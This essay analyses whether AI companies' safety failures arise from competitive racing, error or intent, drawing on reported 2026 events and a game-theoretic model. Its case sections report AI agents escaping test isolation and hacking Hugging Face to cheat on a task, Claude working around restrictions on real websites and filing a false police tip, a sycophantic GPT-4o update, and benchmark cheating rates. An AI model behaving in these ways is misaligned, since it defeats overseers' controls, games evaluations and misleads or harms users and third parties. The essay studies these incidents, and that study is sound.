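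This makes it hard to say how much of the risk each force causes. The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by only 27 more points, or 39% of the gap. The but-for test doesn't resolve this, because under it the contest accounts for 63 points and the externality for 42, a total of 105 points for a gap of 69.

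Gan averages the two orders, which gives the contest 45 points, or about 65%, and the externality 24. Game theorists call this method the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Each member's share is the difference it makes when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. The shares always add up to the whole, and members who contribute equally get equal shares, so each of the thousand farmers who killed the fish would be responsible for a thousandth of the loss.

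An average is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of any policy. In Gan's model, ending the contest would gain 63 points if a government did nothing else, but only 27 if it had already made every lab bear the full danger of its own research. The method also takes much more work when there are more causes. To divide a harm among competition, market power, error and malice, an investigator would have to estimate the outcome for 16 combinations of causes and average over 24 orders.

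### What the model assumes

The 65% is a share of the gap in one scenario, and several of the numbers behind it are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. At that strength, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be to explain a speed that Gan has chosen, and doesn't predict how fast labs race.

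The contest's share of the gap depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second, for an average of 44%. If the risk is below about 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality would push the labs past the assumed speed even without the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of only 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but their medians are close enough to the cut-off to make the 65% look fragile.

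The model also leaves out error, malice and market power. It assumes that every lab knows the true danger, that none wants a catastrophe, and that the prize simply goes to one of them. If a lab raced because it underestimated the risk, the model would not capture that cause. The common rule also serves only the labs' own interests, and does not count what the public would lose in a catastrophe or gain from having better AI sooner.

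Even so, the model gives useful numbers for two of the tests. One is the effect of adding a competitor. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs instead of three, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own danger, a lab may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

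The other is the effect of changing one actor. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule and the other labs are free to respond, those labs cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. In this model, a lab would therefore be wrong to say that its restraint makes no difference, although most of the danger would remain.

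Gan finds one other way to slow the labs to the pace of the common rule, which is for all of them to publish their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would have to weigh the full danger of its research because that research would speed up the whole industry. This works only if the labs publish all their findings without delay. A delay would give the publisher a head start, and secret research would bring back the reason to race. Foreign rivals, which the model omits, could also read the findings.

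### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

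In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by speeding up. But it could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

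Part of this verdict follows from how Gan models audits, which can increase safety work or make it more productive but can't delay a release. If a bad report delayed a launch at every company, the accord would limit speed in practice, whatever its text says. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results, so such delays would depend on the companies' own boards or on a later law. The accord allows for turning the four layers into law. Gan points out that this would make the checks binding but still leave each company free to choose its own speed.

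## The tests applied to AI companies

People have linked several recent events at AI companies to competition, including the White House accord. This section applies the four tests (replacement, information, added competition and agreement) to the accord and four other cases. Because nobody can run these tests as experiments on a real company, the verdicts depend on what the companies wrote, how they reacted when circumstances changed, and what their rivals did.

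### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. The policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

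Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

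The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It also makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
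| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the lake example, this is like an owner promising to run his filter if he has no close competitors or if they all run theirs. Under the policy, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in the situation it expects, in which it has several close rivals and at least one is careless. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

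Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had started to prioritize competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. For example, RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". But the difficulty of providing safeguards doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause, since the old policy was to stop if they weren't ready, and a company without rivals could have stopped and waited. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

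In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the company was basically giving up hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. He gave it credit for admitting this openly before it broke a promise. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) criticised AI leaders who say they can't stop the race to superintelligence but can take part more safely than their competitors. He argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change those circumstances.

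By that standard, a company trapped by competition should be working for a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic has done some of this. Its policy says that outside bodies should ideally govern all the leading developers, and Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation. As listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), these include outside evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

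Anthropic's own review of the old policy weakens the company's case a little. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, so a promise that Anthropic made alone did influence its rivals, although copying a policy is much easier than copying a pause.

A coordination failure is the most likely explanation for the change, but confidence in this is only moderate. Anthropic was also moving towards a public share sale, and even a company with no rivals might want to drop a costly promise before such a sale. The change concerned Anthropic's future actions, so it doesn't prove that the company ever skipped a pause it would otherwise have made. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and one revision gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to approve outside reviewers.

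### Rivals ask to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents during a test. The agents broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their task. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports this and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post.

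On the weekend of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, the game is a stag hunt. Public statements can't show which game the companies are in, since a company could make the same statement in either.

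There were reasons to doubt the companies' sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

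But the calls had costs. AI shares fell that week, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. OpenAI's support is better evidence than Anthropic's, because a company that is behind has less to gain from a slowdown that keeps the companies in the same order.

The federal government could have bound all the American companies, but it resisted. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 8 September. This assumes that China would race whatever the United States did and that no agreement could restrain both countries. Those assumptions may be correct, but the best way to test them would be to offer China a verifiable agreement. The administration may also want to win. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI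 as central to his legacy.

Three weeks later the companies signed the White House accord. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company. Besides the four layers of checks, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

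The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from the same month in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. It also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders wanted binding rules all along, because people give money to politicians for many reasons and Brockman donated before the summer's incidents.

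Signing the accord reveals very little about the companies' motives, because it required so little sacrifice that almost any company would have signed, whether or not it was trapped by competition. A company's position on a bill that set an enforceable limit on the speed of AI development would be far more informative.

There is moderate evidence that the companies are in a trap, probably a stag hunt. The evidence is clearer that the federal government could have tried to end the domestic part of the trap and chose not to. It may have made that choice because it is in a trap with China, because it is mistaken about China's plans, or because it prefers to race.

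### A former researcher's letter

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) suggests that distrust between AI companies may be partly self-serving. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter, which is dated 26 November. The letter describes Anthropic's leaders and staff as sincere and altruistic, but Zarkesh no longer feels confident that the company makes the world better off.

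Zarkesh argues that Anthropic justifies pushing AI forward largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Thinking better of its competitors would make its own speed harder to defend, so the company has an incentive to keep a low opinion of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI. If so, part of the race comes from an error that the people making it have a reason not to correct. Accurate information about OpenAI might not change what Anthropic does, because its staff might not believe it.

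Zarkesh also gives examples of safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. One is the dropped promise to pause. Another is Anthropic's decision, later reversed, to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store what its business customers send. Stored data can help a company detect misuse, but customers who want privacy may go to a rival that keeps nothing. This case would fit the description of a trap if the rivals would also prefer to keep the data, and a common rule would then solve the problem.

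In November OpenAI published figures on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because companies guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would publish theirs. Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of openness about internal progress. But Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may favour a slowdown based on pretraining loss out of self-interest, and that this measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. The figures could also make rivals hurry. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from them that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

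Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. The essay pairs its proposals for legislation with voluntary steps by Anthropic. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for these steps, which include bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

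A Chinese account of the letter, IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), reports that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk more and found Amodei's single sentence on OpenAI's disclosure dismissive. It adds that Zarkesh understands the history behind the distrust. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. A more recent New York Times report, cited by Basu, supports their view. It says OpenAI executives disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

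Zarkesh's account is plausible, but it is one former employee's reading of his colleagues' motives. Researchers could test it by asking Anthropic's staff to predict how competitors' models will do in independent safety tests. If Zarkesh is right, their predictions should be consistently too pessimistic.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

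In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI described what went wrong with a sycophantic model update. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and most users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

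The information test suggests that the harm came from error. OpenAI withdrew the update once it saw how the model behaved in public, without waiting for its rivals to act. If competition had been forcing it to flatter people, it would have had a reason to keep the update. The withdrawal also protected OpenAI's reputation, but that was a reason to act whether or not its rivals did.

The error wasn't entirely innocent, because the testers had given a warning. OpenAI gave more weight to figures showing that users liked the model than to experts' unease about it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to return to the new version every day. A target for daily use can lead to harm even if nobody intends it, much as Wells Fargo's sales quotas led staff to open false accounts. In the Model Penal Code's terms, the release looks closer to negligence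 than to recklessness, because recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, and a vague sense that something was off falls short of that.

Pressure to ship is the least convincing of the three explanations. OpenAI had been updating the model's personality and helpfulness every few months, and its account mentions no rival launch that determined the release date. Another week of testing would probably have done the company little harm. A company without competitors could also have trained its model on users' ratings and made the same mistake.

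Competition may still have made user numbers more important to OpenAI. According to the same New York Times report, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever before, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. These statements came too late to explain the April update, but they suggest what to look for in the records from April, such as messages in which managers defended the release by naming a rival.

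Error is therefore the most likely immediate cause, and the pursuit of engagement made such an error more likely. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, but so many users complained that the company brought the old one back for paying customers. A similar release would be harder to call an error now, because OpenAI knows that flattery can hurt people and that some people will pay for it.

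### Claude on real websites

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

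In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times.

This looks mainly like an accident in a poorly isolated test. Anthropic gained nothing from the false tip, and it cut off internet access without waiting for its rivals to do so. The model was also small and had been on sale since October 2025, so a hurried launch is unlikely to be the cause. A company with no competitors could have connected the same model to the same websites.

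Other companies' accidents complicate this verdict. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments. All these companies may be too rushed to build safe tests, or the cause may be a training method they share. Developers train agents to finish difficult tasks, and an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a restriction as another obstacle. More time would help if the cause is haste, but if it is the training method, companies need better training and stricter isolation.

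Error is also a weaker excuse when incidents repeat. Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its models in July and a fourth by 10 September. By then it knew that a model under test could reach real systems. If it left other tests connected because isolating them would have delayed its work, the later cases were at least partly a choice. The report that OpenAI ignored warnings already suggests that choice played a part there too.

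We can be fairly confident that error caused the false police tip. There is less evidence about why Anthropic took two months to find and report it. Internal records could change the verdict of error if they showed that staff asked for isolated tests or closer monitoring and managers refused in order to keep up with a competitor.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, which Futurism described that month, found that the thieves had prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

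The thieves' part in this is the clearest case of intent among the five. They knowingly stole for money, and would have done so even if other thieves had promised not to. More competition among exchanges wouldn't have removed their motive either.

The role of AI is less clear. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps didn't need AI. Under the NESS test, the tool is a cause if the method the thieves actually used would have failed without it. It can be a cause even if the money would have been stolen anyway. Thieves with months to prepare and people willing to pose as recruiters or applicants might have found another way in if Binance had never installed the tool.

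Binance may also have erred by giving the tool too much access or protecting it badly. If so, accurate information would have helped Binance but not changed the thieves' plans. Competition would be part of the explanation if Binance installed the tool hastily to keep up with other exchanges, but that would need its own evidence, such as a security review that managers cut short because a rival had launched something similar. Without such evidence, the theft can be attributed to the thieves' intent with high confidence, while Binance's share of the blame remains uncertain.

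### When companies under the same pressure differ

Companies that face similar competition don't always produce equally safe systems. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
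| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The top and bottom rates differ by a factor of almost 80, but small differences mean much less. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between Astra and Claude, but not the gap between Claude and Grok.

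The low scores are evidence against the claim that competition makes frequent cheating unavoidable. OpenAI and Anthropic face intense competition and sell some of the most capable models, yet their models seldom cheated in these tests. A developer whose model cheats in half of its runs would have to explain why it couldn't keep cheating similarly rare.

A developer might truthfully answer that it didn't know how to reduce cheating. The results don't show whether it tried and failed or chose to spend its effort elsewhere. Its records could help, by showing whether it measured cheating before release and how many people worked on the problem. Its response to the tracker could help too, because a developer that quickly cut the rate once customers started comparing scores probably already had the skill but lacked a strong enough reason to use it.

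Treating a score as a measure of a company's character is risky, because the rates for Google's two models are nearly 55 percentage points apart. Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and Google may have learned to prevent cheating since. The two models may also face different competition, because customers for cheaper models may care more about price.

The spread also doesn't rule out an effect from competition. If competition made every model worse by raising its rate by half a percentage point, the differences between models would stay the same. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with models that companies developed under less competitive pressure.

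Good test scores may not carry over to real work. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI's model had the lowest rate in December, but in July other OpenAI agents had hacked a company to cheat on a task. The improvement could be real, since OpenAI had strong reason to work on the problem after the hack, but the tracker's 25 scenarios are too few to establish that OpenAI has solved it.

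### OpenAI's pause in August

Companies also change over time, and OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face attack partly tests whether a developer can hold back alone. Reports that it paused a large training run are broadly correct, as OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources towards safety. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, describes an overhaul of its research and training systems.

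According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. It cited the July attack and tests suggesting that its forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities.

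OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks without an agreement and while under commercial pressure. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, which disappointed some investors. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. If any leading company had a good case for saying it couldn't afford to pause, it was OpenAI.

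But a delay of only two weeks has a small effect unless the race is close to its end. If two evenly matched rivals could finish at any time in a two-year period, it lowers the delayed company's chance of finishing first from 50% to about 48%. If the period is only two months, the chance falls to about 30%. The pause therefore shows that a company can accept a brief delay, but it is little evidence of whether a company could stop for a year, or in the last weeks of a close race.

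The pause also had little effect on the models OpenAI was about to release. Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since another escape could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. The pause therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a loss to protect others.

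Some readers quoted in the Yicai article doubted the stated motive. They suggested that a company could use safety as an excuse when a training run was going badly, and that outsiders could not tell the difference. OpenAI promised a technical report, but an outside evaluator with access to the training records would be more convincing.

OpenAI may have paused a second time. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, describes a halt from 20 September to all training and evaluation of OpenAI's top models after another model escaped its test environment. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI has needed to pause more than once and was willing to do so each time.

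Anthropic's decision in November to delay a pretraining run strengthens the evidence for unilateral restraint. It is also relevant to whether the companies are in a race to the bottom, in which developers would copy a rival's cuts to safety but not its caution, because Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI had. Two decisions are too few to show whether Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's restraint, as a company in a stag hunt would, or both companies were responding to the same alarming events that summer.

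Monitoring may provide a better test than either pause, because it requires extra computing power for as long as training continues. OpenAI's new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do the same work with a sixth less computing power. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring while competitors do without it, the company has more freedom than it would in a strict trap. If it cuts the monitoring soon after a rival does, the case for a trap becomes much stronger.
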